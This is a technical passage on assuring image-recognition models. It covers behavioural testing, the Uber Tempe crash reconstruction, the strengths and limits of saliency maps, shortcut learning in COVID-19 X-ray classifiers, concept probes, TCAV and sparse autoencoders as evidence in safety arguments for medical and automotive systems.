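Better behavioural tests could have caught the pneumonia problem, and Zech and colleagues measured it with one. But in two of their five comparisons, the models did no better at the hospitals they were trained on than at new ones, so a developer who tested at one of those new hospitals would have seen nothing wrong. If a test at each new hospital had a 60% chance of revealing the problem, a test at one hospital would miss it 40% of the time, and independent tests at three would all miss it in 0.4³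 = 6.4% of cases. Five comparisons are too few to establish that rate, but the calculation supports the FDA's suggestion of at least three sites.

A poor score on an external test also doesn't identify the cause. Accuracy may fall because the model relies on a hospital's markers, because the new patients have milder disease, or because the two hospitals' doctors label pneumonia differently. The developer can investigate by covering the markers and testing again, or by examining the network. The poor score is enough reason not to sell the model to the new hospital, but the developer needs to know the cause to repair the model.

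### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what the software had recorded. The table, based on the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), shows how the software classified the woman.

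| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
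| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

The sensors detected the pedestrian when the car was about 350 feet (107 metres) away, travelling at 44 mph. At the software's braking limit of 7 m/s², the car could have stopped in about 28 metres once the brakes had reached that level. But whenever the software changed its classification of her, it discarded her previous positions, so it had no movement from which to predict that she would cross. The goals it could assign to a pedestrian also did not include crossing the road away from a crosswalk.

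When the software finally detected the emergency, it was designed to delay braking for one second in case of a false alarm. It would then brake hard only if that could prevent the collision, and by then it could not. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the safety driver's failure to watch the road while she looked at her phone, and listed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks among the contributing factors.

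A per-frame detection rate would have given almost no warning of the danger, because the sensors had detected an object in the road for more than five seconds. The relevant test was of the whole system, with a dummy pushing a bicycle across a closed road at night, away from a crosswalk. Uber had reason to run it, since its operators met people crossing this way and practised for it with motorised dummies. Such a test could have exposed the danger without anyone analysing a neural network. Engineers could also have found the discarded tracking history, the missing goal and the braking delay by reviewing the design. Analysing the network might have explained why the classification kept changing, but the car should have coped with an uncertain classification anyway.

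After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep the tracking history, allow for people crossing anywhere, and brake without the delay. In its own simulation, the new version identified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and avoided hitting her. Volvo simulated the factory-fitted emergency braking that Uber had switched off, assuming ideal sensors. The simulated car avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and slowed to below 10 mph in the other three.

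Uber's fleet had already driven the route about 50,000 times. Even if none of those trips had hit a pedestrian, the 3/*n* rule would only have ruled out a rate of pedestrian collisions above about one in 17,000 trips. That limit assumes comparable trips with the same software, and it doesn't account for the safety drivers, who could take over before a failure became a collision. Repeating the route was no substitute for deliberately testing a hazard the company already knew about.

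### What finite testing leaves open

Tests can miss conditions that are rare for any one car but common across a fleet. Suppose one stop sign in 10,000 has a sticker that always makes a particular detector fail. A random test of 10,000 signs has a 37% chance of containing no such sign. If it contains one, the overall detection rate falls by a hundredth of a percentage point and the detector still passes the test. If 100,000 cars each drive past 20 stop signs a day, together they miss a stickered sign about 200 times a day.

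A test also cannot distinguish between two networks that give the same outputs on every test image. One may recognise the sign's shape and lettering while the other responds to a patch of red at the roadside, and their outputs will match until a sign fades or a red advertisement appears.

Once someone suspects that stickers make the detector miss signs, the suspicion is easy to test. If the detector finds all of 59 independently chosen signs with stickers, the tester can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 5% of such signs. An analysis of the network's internals could give someone a reason to suspect stickers, and the test would show whether the suspicion was right.

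## Check which parts of the image drive the output

Engineers who want to use the network itself to find what to test, such as stickers on stop signs, often start with saliency maps. A saliency map scores each part of an image by its influence on the output, and usually shows the scores as colours laid over the image. Influence can be calculated in several ways, which can give different maps for the same image. The draft of ISO/PAS 8800 listed saliency maps among its training measures in Annex G, and many medical imaging papers print them beside their results.

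### Gradient maps

A gradient map shows, for each pixel *x*, ∂*S*/∂*x*, the rate at which the score *S* for one class changes as that pixel gets brighter. The calculation is similar to the one used in training to find how the loss changes with each weight, but the weights are held fixed. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) illustrates gradient maps with a model that has only two inputs, *S* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂. The map consists of the two weights. If they are 3 and 0.1, the first pixel has 30 times as much influence on the score per unit of brightness.

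In a real network, the gradient describes only the effect of tiny changes to the image, so it can be misleading. Suppose the score rises one-for-one with the brightness of a patch until the brightness reaches 1, then stays level. At a brightness of 2 the gradient is 0, so the map shows the patch as irrelevant, although blacking it out would lower the score by 1.

Integrated Gradients corrects this by moving the pixel from a baseline, often black, to its actual value. It averages the gradient along the way and multiplies the average by the total change in brightness. In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the way and 0 for the second, so the average is 0.5 and the result is 2 × 0.5 = 1. But the result depends on the baseline, and with a black baseline, a black pixel always scores 0. The air around a collapsed lung looks dark on an X-ray, so the map could leave out the sign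 that a radiologist looks for.

### Grad-CAM

Pixel-by-pixel maps tend to look like scattered dots. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, worked instead with the last convolutional layer, where each filter's grid of activations (its feature map) responds to something more complex than an edge but still keeps its position in the image. Their method first gives each feature map *A*ᵏ a weight, which is the average gradient of the class score *y* over the map's *Z* cells:

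*α*ₖ = (1/*Z*) Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂*y*/∂*A*ᵏᵢⱼ

It then adds up the weighted maps and replaces negative totals with zero:

*L* = max(0, Σₖ *α*ₖ*A*ᵏ)

Suppose a pneumonia classifier has two feature maps of four cells each. The first responds to cloudy patches and the second to sharp rib edges. The gradient of the pneumonia score is 0.5 in every cell of the first map and −0.2 in every cell of the second, so the average gradients are also 0.5 and −0.2.

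| | Upper left | Upper right | Lower left | Lower right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map 1, cloudy patches | 0 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Map 2, sharp rib edges | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 0.5 × map 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| −0.2 × map 2 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Sum | −1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Only the upper right lights up. The lower right also contains a cloudy patch, but the rib edges there cancel it out. The upper left counts against pneumonia, but the map doesn't show this because the last step removes negative values. Selvaraju and colleagues included this step because they wanted to show what supports a class, and they found that the maps located objects less well without it. An engineer investigating a missed case needs to know what lowered the score, so they should look at the sum before this step.

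Grad-CAM maps are also coarse. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) describes a network trained on X-rays 320 pixels wide. Its last feature maps are 10 cells wide, so each cell covers a square of 32 by 32 pixels. At that scale, a distant stop sign 20 pixels across could fit inside one cell. Software enlarges the map smoothly to fit the image, which makes the map look more precise than it is.

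Chapagai and colleagues also point out that in many networks the map only breaks the score down by location. If the network averages each feature map and takes a weighted sum, as theirs does, the map's values before the last step add up to the score minus a constant, apart from a scaling factor. In the example they add up to 1, which is what the two feature maps contribute to the pneumonia score. An assurance case that cites a confident output and a bright map as two items of evidence therefore counts much of the same information twice.

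### Occlusion

Occlusion provides behavioural evidence, because it needs no access to the network's internals. The tester slides a grey square across the image, runs the network at each position and records how far the score falls. A related method, LIME, hides many combinations of regions and fits a simple linear model to the resulting scores.

The main drawback of occlusion is computing time. Moving a 32-pixel square across a 320-pixel image in steps of 16 pixels takes 19 × 19 = 361 runs of the model, while Grad-CAM takes one forward pass and part of a backward pass. Selvaraju and colleagues found that the two methods gave very similar maps for their example images.

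Occlusion can also mislead. The training images probably contained no grey squares, so the score may fall because the covered image is unlike them. If pneumonia shows in both lungs, covering the affected patch in either lung alone may barely change the score, so both patches look unimportant.

### Randomising the weights

A map may look sensible but contain little information about the network. Adebayo and colleagues tested for this by erasing what a network had learned. They replaced its weights with random numbers, one layer at a time from the output back to the input, and compared the maps before and after. In another test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of the wrong labels. A method that gives the same map for this network and for one trained on the correct labels can't explain the link between images and labels.

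Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed substantially when the weights were randomized. Guided Backprop, a variant that discards negative gradients as they pass back through the network, gave almost the same maps with random weights, and so did its combination with Grad-CAM. These maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without any training. The result for Integrated Gradients was mixed, because the numbers changed but a person could still make out the shape of the bird in the photograph after several blocks of layers had been randomized. Looking at the maps is therefore a poor way to judge them.

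*Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020) applied the weight test to eight methods on chest X-rays. A method passed if randomising the weights changed its maps at least as much as switching to a different patient's image did. Five of the eight failed for collapsed lungs, but only two for pneumonia. Guided Backprop passed for both conditions, contrary to the earlier result.

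*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) suggests that such disagreements arise because the outcome depends on the images and the task. It tested Guided Backprop on composite images with two objects, only one of which determined the label, and the method passed. A developer therefore can't rely on someone else's pass on other images. The developer has to run the check on the product's own network and data, with a measure of change chosen in advance.

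### Comparing maps with radiologists' markings

Arun and colleagues also compared the maps with areas that experts had marked. They treated every pixel as a detection and calculated the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect. For comparison, they used networks trained specifically to locate the disease, and an "average mask", identical for every patient, made by averaging the markings on all the training and validation images.

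| | Collapsed lung | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Best saliency method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Average mask | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |

Only XRAI, which builds up regions using Integrated Gradients, was significantly better at localisation than the average mask, a guess that ignores the patient. The other seven methods were no better than that guess. But XRAI failed the randomisation check on both diseases because its maps changed too little when randomisation removed what the network had learned. Grad-CAM passed the check on both.

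Training the same architecture twice often produced noticeably different saliency maps. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, maps from the saliency method XRAI scored 0.643 for collapsed lungs, compared with 0.976 for networks trained to locate them. The maps may differ because the two networks rely on different evidence, rather than because of a fault in the saliency method.

*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) added a human benchmark. Two radiologists marked ten kinds of finding, and three others marked the same images to show how closely experts agree. One measure was the hit rate, the share of maps whose brightest pixel lies inside the marked area. Grad-CAM was generally the best of seven methods, but its hit rate was on average 29.4% worse than the radiologists'. The gap was widest for findings that were small,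 had complicated shapes or appeared in several places.

When a map's brightest point misses the relevant part of the image, it is hard to tell why. The network was excellent at detecting support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, in X-rays, yet the map's brightest point landed on the device only 35.7% of the time. The network may have recognised these patients by something else, or it may have used the device and Grad-CAM highlighted the wrong place. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements can't distinguish between the two.

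A map that overlaps with a lesion is ambiguous evidence too. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026) argues that this overlap measures agreement with an annotation, while the output may depend on other pixels. Its example is a widely used set of brain scans in which a model can predict tumour type from parts of the image outside the tumour. Training a network to produce maps that overlap more with the tumours would improve its score against the markings without showing that it had stopped using the rest of the scan.

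### Can a map reveal a wrong answer?

More recently, Chapagai and colleagues studied whether maps could be used to warn users that a particular finding was probably false. They trained two networks on X-rays from one American hospital, then tested them on 25,554 X-rays from that hospital, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi.

For each finding, they measured the map's concentration on the chest by dividing the chest's share of the map's total by its share of the image. If the chest fills 60% of the image and receives 90% of the map's total, the concentration is 0.9/0.6 = 1.5. An evenly spread map scores 1. They then calculated how often a randomly chosen correct finding had a higher concentration than a randomly chosen false one, which would be 0.5 if concentration were unrelated to whether a finding was correct.

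For the convolutional network, the figure was 0.484 at the training hospital and 0.618 in Hanoi. The network's confidence, measured by the score's distance from the decision threshold, did better at both, with 0.646 and 0.685. Adding the maps to a confidence-based warning system hardly helped anywhere and made the warnings worse in Hanoi. A map concentrated on the chest was a very slight sign of error at the training hospital but a sign of a correct finding in Hanoi, so a rule learned at the training hospital was wrong in Hanoi.

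Both networks had passed the randomisation check, so their maps depended on what they had learned. But a confident false alarm usually comes from something in the chest that looks like disease, and the map then highlights the same region as for a real case. Concentration on the whole chest is a crude measure, and the researchers didn't test how radiologists would use the maps. A stricter measure might do better, but it would need expert markings that a hospital doesn't have for new patients.

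The study also found a failure that no map would show. The convolutional network's sensitivity to fluid in the lungs (oedema) fell from 42.4% to 0.8% at Stanford, even though it still ranked patients with oedema above others fairly well. The decision threshold from the first hospital was wrong for Stanford, and a small sample of labelled Stanford images would be enough to discover this.

### Transformers, 3D scans and object detectors

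Grad-CAM works less well on transformers, a design used in many newer image models that divides the image into patches and calculates how much each patch should draw on every other. On 520 findings that radiologists had also located, Chapagai and colleagues measured hit rates of 57.5% for the convolutional network, 38.1% for the transformer and 88.8% for the radiologists. The transformer's Grad-CAM maps also agreed poorly with maps from two other methods. A manufacturer that changes architecture therefore has to validate its explanation method again.

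*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) describes a transformer designed to be easier to interpret and applies the randomisation check to it. The maps changed a great deal, which the paper takes as a sign that they show what the model sees. The check doesn't establish this, because a map can change completely with the weights and still highlight the wrong pixels.

Testing a map by altering the image also requires a different technique for transformers. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI, recommends making the transformer ignore the chosen patches instead of filling them with a fixed colour or noise. It adds that medical imaging researchers don't yet commonly do this, so some published scores for transformer maps may partly reflect the network's response to the unfamiliar colour or noise.

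Three-dimensional scans are harder still. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, a radiologist rated 150 Grad-CAM maps from a convolutional network without knowing which method had produced them. Only 37 highlighted the slice that contained the lesion, and none highlighted the lesion's core.

Carmakers have less evidence to use, since most research on explanations concerns networks that give one label to a whole image. An engineer explaining a detector's output has to choose a box, then decide whether to explain its position or its class score. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applied the randomisation tests to detectors. When a detector misses a pedestrian, it reports no box for that person, so the engineer has to look for a rejected candidate box nearby and, if there is one, work out what kept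 its score low. Standard Grad-CAM doesn't show which parts of the image lowered a score.

### Shortcuts in COVID-19 classifiers

The best-known use of saliency maps came early in the pandemic, when dozens of studies reported networks that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee at the University of Washington doubted these results because many of the studies had taken their COVID-19 images from one source and their healthy ones from another. The Allen School (2021), the university's computer science school, calls this worst-case confounding. A network trained on such data can score well by recognising which collection an image came from, without learning anything about the disease.

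According to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, a research team built a model representative of the published ones, then created and audited hundreds of variants, partly because chance in training can produce different models. Performance dropped when the team tested the models on X-rays from new sources, and the team then looked for the cause.

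The saliency maps highlighted parts of the lungs, but also areas near the edge of the image and the letters and arrows that hospital staff place on an X-ray to mark left and right. This suggested a shortcut but didn't prove one, because a saliency map shows which areas influence the output, but not which features of those areas matter. So the team trained generative networks to turn X-rays without COVID-19 into images that resembled the positive ones, and the reverse. The networks changed the markers and the brightness of the borders as well as the lungs, which showed what distinguished the two collections. The team could then edit the suspected features in real X-rays and see whether the output changed.

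Records of where the images came from raised the suspicion, external tests showed that the models failed, and the maps helped to identify the features responsible. The maps saved a lot of guessing, but this case doesn't show that they would have revealed the problem on their own.

### The argument over explanations as assurance

The best-known objection comes from Ghassemi and colleagues, who argued in 2021 that current explanation methods can't reassure a doctor about the result for an individual patient, and that thorough validation is a better basis for trust. A heat map over the lower left lung doesn't show whether the network responded to an infection, a rib or the texture of the image. The doctor has to guess, and will tend to assume that the network responded to what a doctor would notice.

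Later evidence mostly supports them. Chapagai and colleagues found that false alarms usually came with maps as plausible as those for correct findings. They also cite a randomised study of clinicians in which explanations did not offset the harm from a biased model. Many clinicians also don't find the maps informative. When seven radiologists assessed five maps for *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025), none agreed that the maps were specific. Surgeons in *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition* gave saliency maps the lowest average rating of the explanation types they tried. Some complained that the maps emphasised obvious anatomy and neglected the nearby areas where operating is most dangerous.

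The usual defence of explanation methods is that they can be good at finding faults even if they can't certify that there are none. In Diagnostic Imaging's *Shortcuts are bad even for AI*, Janizek draws this lesson from the COVID-19 work and recommends using them to audit medical AI. *Explainable AI (XAI) in image segmentation in medicine, industry, and beyond* (Gipiškis, Tsai and Kurasova, 2024) reports that even some critics accept such exploratory use.

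A calculation with invented figures shows why both sides can be right. Suppose 30% of pneumonia models rely on a hospital's marker. A review of saliency maps raises the alarm for 40% of those models and, mistakenly, for 5% of the others. After an alarm, the probability that the model relies on the marker is

(0.3 × 0.4) / (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.05) = 77%

If the review finds nothing, the probability is

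(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.95) = 21%

The alarm raises the probability from 30% to 77%, which is enough to justify an investigation, but a clean review lowers it only to 21%, which is too high to support a safety claim. To make a clean review stronger evidence, the developer has to raise the 40% detection rate, and measure it by planting markers in the training images of comparable networks and counting how often reviewers notice.

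That detection rate may be low for shortcuts nobody expects. Gipiškis and colleagues cite research that questions whether explanations reveal a misleading pattern to users who don't already know about it. Reviewers who know to look for markers will notice a bright spot over one. But if the network relies on the grain of images from portable scanners, the map may highlight the whole of the lungs, and reviewers would see nothing wrong.

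### A procedure for using saliency maps

A developer can get most of the benefit, and avoid the worst mistakes, in four steps.

1. Write down the expected region before anyone sees a map. For the pneumonia classifier this is the lungs, and the list of suspicious regions includes markers, tubes and image borders. For a pedestrian detector, the team has to decide in advance whether a shadow or the road surface is acceptable evidence. People judge an appealing explanation too kindly, and it is easy to find a reason for a bright patch afterwards.
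2. Run the randomisation check on the product's own network and images. If the maps hardly change, choose another method.
3. Score the maps against expert markings, and compare the result with an average mask. Include the network's wrong answers as well as its right ones, and report each type of finding separately. Chapagai and colleagues' convolutional network had a hit rate of 96.4% for enlarged hearts at the training hospital but only 5.3% for thickened lung linings in Hanoi, and an overall average would conceal this.
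4. Alter the image. Remove or replace the region that the map highlights, and do the same to a region of equal size that it doesn't highlight. Fill both with realistic content, such as tissue from a similar X-ray.

Suppose removing a marker lowers the average pneumonia score for 200 patients from 0.90 to 0.55, while altering a patch of the same size elsewhere lowers it only to 0.88. Then the marker clearly influences the output. If both alterations lower the score to 0.55 instead, the network is probably reacting to the editing.

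| Check | What a pass shows | What a fail shows |
|---|---|---|
| Randomisation | The maps depend on what the network learned, though they may still highlight the wrong pixels | The method is unsuitable for this network; the network itself may be fine |
| Expert markings | The maps agree with the experts about where the disease is | The network uses other evidence, or the method misplaces it |
| Altering a suspicious region | The output doesn't depend on that region alone in the images tested | The network relies on the region, and the team should correct the data and retrain |

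The last check is a behavioural test, so the assurance case can cite it without the maps. A developer who wants credit for clean maps must also submit the rate at which the maps revealed planted shortcuts.

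## Check which concepts and features the model uses

A saliency map doesn't show which feature of a highlighted region matters, so engineers also examine the activations. The weakest claim is that the activations contain information about a concept, such as "leg" or "drain". A stronger claim is that the output shifts when this information changes slightly, and a still stronger one is that the network behaves differently when the information is removed. The most ambitious claim describes how the information passes through the network, from the image to the output.

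### Reading a concept from the activations

A concept probe is a simple classifier trained on activations to test whether a named concept can be read from them. Suppose one layer of a pedestrian detector has 256 filters. At each position in its grid, the layer produces a list of 256 activations, *a*. An engineer collects images in which people have marked the legs, runs them through the detector without changing its weights, and trains the probe to predict whether each position shows a leg:

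P(leg) = 1/(1 + e^−(*v*·*a* + *b*))

The probe has one weight per filter. It multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the products, which is written *v*·*a*. The list of weights, *v*, is the concept vector. Moving the activations in its direction raises the probe's output for "leg".

*On Background Bias of Post-Hoc Concept Embeddings in Computer Vision DNNs* (Schwalbe, Mikriukov and colleagues, 2025) explains why engineers keep the probe this simple. The image already contains all the information needed to find the legs, so a powerful probe could find them even if the network merely copied its input. A linear probe can succeed only if the network has already done most of the computation needed to detect them. But its success doesn't show that later layers use the result.

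The usual score for a probe is intersection over union (IoU), the overlap measure that developers also use for a detector's boxes. It compares the area the probe marks as "leg" with the leg's true area.

### Body parts in object detectors

In *Verification of Size Invariance in DNN Activations using Concept Embeddings* (2021), Schwalbe, then at the car-parts supplier Continental, looked for body-part concepts inside three standard networks. Earlier probes had scored below 0.05 on such parts, a score that a probe can get by marking the whole image as "leg". She changed how the probes were trained and got much better results, especially in Mask R-CNN, a large network that detects people and other objects. The concept vectors for hand and arm were similar, as were those for leg and foot, while the one for eye differed most from the rest.

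Schwalbe also tested whether the networks represent the legs of distant people differently from those of near ones. Separate probes for each size category did no better than one probe for all sizes, and in the best layers their vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.7 to the common vector. She concluded that the representation is mostly independent of size. But a similarity of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees, and the vector for distant people deviated most. A car has to brake early for those people, so a developer would want to repeat this test on the product's own detector.

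A later study, *Enabling Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Perception Tasks Using Fuzzy Logic* by Schwalbe, Wirth and Schmid (2022), compared Mask R-CNN with a smaller detector, EfficientDet D1. The table gives the IoU for each body part at the probe's best threshold.

| Body part | Mask R-CNN | EfficientDet D1 |
|---|---|---|
| Eye | 0.436 | 0.340 |
| Arm | 0.330 | 0.305 |
| Leg | 0.326 | 0.310 |
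| Ankle | 0.210 | 0.142 |
| Wrist | 0.184 | 0.150 |

The concept "leg" can be read from both detectors, but only roughly. Part of the error arises because the researchers generated the leg areas in the reference data from marked joints instead of tracing real outlines. They did not train a probe for the whole head, and "eye" is the closest substitute.

### Sensitivity along a concept's direction

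Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), which Kim and colleagues published in 2018, measures how the output responds when the activations move slightly in a concept's direction. Let *f*(*x*) be the layer's activations for image *x*, and let *h* be the part of the network that turns those activations into the score for one class. The sensitivity for that image is

*S*(*x*) = ∇*h*(*f*(*x*)) · *v*

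where ∇*h* lists the gradient of the score with respect to each activation. The TCAV score for the class is the share of its images with a positive sensitivity:

TCAV = (number of images with *S*(*x*) > 0) / (number of images)

If "leg" raises the person score in 170 of 200 pedestrian images, the TCAV score is 0.85. The engineer has to compare this with the scores for vectors trained on random sets of images, because a meaningless direction can also score high by chance. TCAV also doesn't measure the size of the effect. If the sensitivity were 0.001 in all 200 images, the TCAV score would be 1, even though legs would hardly affect the person score.

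Two invented detectors show how a concept can be present but unused. Each has only two activations, which for a certain image are *a* = (2, 4). The leg vector in both is *v* = (0.6, 0.8), so the probe reads the same amount of "leg" in both, 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 4 = 4.4. To remove the concept, an engineer subtracts this amount along the vector:

*a*′ = *a* − (*v*·*a*)*v* = (2, 4) − 4.4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (−0.64, 0.48)

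| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Formula for the person score | *a*₁ + 0.5*a*₂ − 1 | 0.8*a*₁ − 0.6*a*₂ + 3.8 |
| Score before removal | 3 (95% probability) | 3 (95%) |
| Sensitivity to "leg" | 1 | 0 |
| Score after removal | −1.4 (20%) | 3 (95%) |

Detectors A and B give identical outputs on this image, and no probe could distinguish them. But A depends on the legs, so unlike B, it would probably miss a person standing behind a parked car.

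### Removing a concept from a real detector

In this example, the sensitivity predicts the effect of removal exactly, since detector A's score drops by 1 × 4.4. Later layers of a real network are not linear, so engineers have to carry out the removal to learn its effect. Besides subtracting a direction, they can set activations to zero, replace them with their average over many images, or copy them from another image, according to *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, a review by Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026).

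Copying activations from one run into another is called activation patching. Cirillo and colleagues demonstrate it on an image transformer that classifies sounds from pictures of their frequencies. They ran the network on a recording of rain, but replaced some of its activations with those from a recording of a vacuum cleaner. Patching one module in the first block raised the vacuum cleaner score from 0.002 to 7.753 and changed the network's answer. Patching either of the next two blocks also changed the answer. These results are direct evidence that the network uses the patched activations, but only for one pair of recordings.

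Removal can also damage a network in ways unrelated to the concept. In the example above, it produced an activation of −0.64, which is impossible for a layer that replaces negative values with zero. Developers therefore need controls. Suppose removing "leg" from a detector lowers its detection rate on 1,000 pedestrians from 95% to 70%, while removing equally large amounts along random directions lowers it to 94%. The drop is then due to something in the leg direction. To check whether that something is the legs themselves, the developer can repeat the removal on people whose legs are hidden behind a van. If detection falls as much for them, the direction probably carries other information too, such as an upright shape. If detection doesn't fall whether or not the legs are visible, the detector may still use legs, because another part of the network may hold a second copy of the information.

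Schwalbe, Wirth and Schmid did not remove the body-part information from their detectors, so we don't know whether those detectors use the leg information that the probes found. Behavioural tests on other detectors suggest that legs matter. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) compared people with hidden joints to people with visible ones, using a measure of unequal treatment that is zero if a detector finds both groups equally well. This measure averaged 21.1% for joints in the lower body, 12.2% for the upper body and 4.7% for points on the head. The detectors also missed people more often if their legs were together, a common stance for people waiting to cross.

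Probes identified "eye" better than "leg" in both of Schwalbe's detectors, yet hiding points on the head had the smallest effect in the behavioural study. The networks differ, so this is only a rough comparison, but it is a reason not to assume that a concept with a high probe score is important to the network.

### Concept analysis in an ISO 26262 argument

Schwalbe's work aimed to support a safety argument from the start. In *Concept Enforcement and Modularization as Methods for the ISO 26262 Safety Argumentation*, Schwalbe and Schels (2020) set out part of an assurance case in Goal Structuring Notation. To argue that a network is unlikely to contain systematic faults, the developer has to show that it performs safely on representative tests, that it is robust, and that it uses the correct concepts and relations. Concept analysis supplies evidence for "NN uses essential concepts", which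 is one part of the last claim.

Their experiment looked for the digits on speed limit signs in a classifier that recognised 15 types of German road sign with 98.2% accuracy. For the digit 3, the best probe reached an average overlap of 0.473 over ten runs. When they omitted a preliminary training step, the same type of probe reached only 0.094 on the same classifier and digit. An engineer who had tried only the second procedure might have concluded that the network did not represent the digit. A failed probe is therefore poor evidence that a concept is absent, and this matters most when the concept is an artefact that the developer hopes not to find.

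The probe shows that the digits can be read from the network, which doesn't establish the argument's claim that the network uses them. For speed limits, that claim is easy to support. Signs for 30 and 50 differ only in the first digit, so a classifier that reliably tells them apart must use information about that digit, unless it can tell them apart by their backgrounds. This reasoning doesn't work for a pedestrian detector, which could recognise people by legs, heads, shadows or a mixture. Schwalbe and Schels mention the derivative along the concept vector as a measure of how much a concept contributes. They also propose retraining a network to respect chosen concepts if it turns out not to.

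If probes can find body parts in a detector's internal features, developers can also check its output for contradictions. Schwalbe, Wirth and Schmid tested the rule that limbs and eyes belong to a person. If a probe finds a leg where the detector reports nobody, the detector may have missed someone. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the rule scored about 0.63 at picking out images with missed people for Mask R-CNN and 0.70 for EfficientDet. One setting found at least 98% of EfficientDet's faulty images, with at least 60% of its alarms correct. However, the study's other scores suggest that about 60% of the images were faulty, in which case an alarm on every image would have done as well. A stricter setting was more useful because at least 95% of its alarms were correct, although it may have found only a tenth of the faulty images.

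The researchers then looked at the images that broke the rule most clearly. EfficientDet had missed people whose faces were only slightly hidden, and Mask R-CNN had confused people with animals and puppets. A development team can respond by adding such images to its training data. Because the test images were labelled, a conventional test would have counted the same errors, but it would not have grouped them by cause.

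### Shortcuts in the probe itself

A probe learns from examples, so it can pick up its own shortcuts. If most training images of horses show them in fields, the probe may learn to treat grass as part of "horse". Schwalbe, Mikriukov and colleagues tested for this in probes on seven networks by cutting objects out of images and pasting them onto other backgrounds. Road scenes lowered the IoU for many concepts. With one common type of probe, it fell by 9.7% for street signs, 6.8% for cars and 2.3% for people, relative to arbitrary backgrounds. Machine rooms lowered it further, by 27.5% for cars.

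According to the paper, such a bias could hide a network's failure to recognise animals on roads. Its figures only weakly support that example, because the scores for horses, cows and sheep on roads changed by 1.2% or less. Building the probe differently also turned the small loss for people into a gain of 1.9%. Still, a developer whose probe works less well on roads needs to know why. The paper's remedy is to retrain the probe on objects with random backgrounds. If the weakness disappears, it came from the probe's examples. If it persists, it may lie in the network, and the developer can test the detector on the same backgrounds.

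### Sparse autoencoders

Probes find only the concepts that someone thought to look for, and researchers cannot get a full list of what a network represents by looking at its neurons. In their review *Unboxing the Black Box*, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) describe the main obstacle, polysemanticity, which means that one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A widely held hypothesis is that a network can represent more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in the activations.

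A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to recover those directions. It turns the activations *a* into a longer list of features *h*, most of them zero, and then tries to rebuild the activations from that list:

*h* = max(0, *W*₁*a* + *b*₁)

*â* = *W*₂*h* + *b*₂

Training adjusts the weights *W* and constants *b* to minimise

‖*a* − *â*‖² + *λ* Σ |*h*ᵢ|

where the first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction, the second penalises the use of many features, and *λ* sets the balance between them.

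Suppose a layer has two neurons, and an autoencoder has learned three features: a drain with direction (1, 0), a rib edge with direction (0, 1) and infected tissue with direction (0.6, 0.8). An X-ray produces the activations (1.2, 1.6). The autoencoder can rebuild them exactly as 2 units of infected tissue, or as 1.2 units of drain plus 1.6 of rib edge. The penalty is 2*λ* for the first solution and 2.8*λ* for the second, so training favours the first. This is usually the right choice, because simple explanations are more often true. But if the X-ray shows a drain crossing a rib, the analysis will wrongly indicate infected tissue.

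The features come without names, so a person or a language model looks at the images that activate each one most strongly and suggests what those images have in common. Cirillo and colleagues caution that the list is not guaranteed to include the concept an engineer is interested in. If a developer finds no feature for hospital markers, the network may not have one, or the autoencoder may have failed to separate it from other features.

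### Applications to medical images

In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on the outputs of large, general-purpose medical imaging networks. The features reproduced up to 94.1% of the variation in those outputs. Ten of them recovered up to 87.8% of the performance on further tasks, and a language model could describe what specific features stood for. These are good results for a compact description of an image. The missing variation is more worrying for assurance, because it is 5.9% even in the best case and a shortcut could depend on a small part of it.

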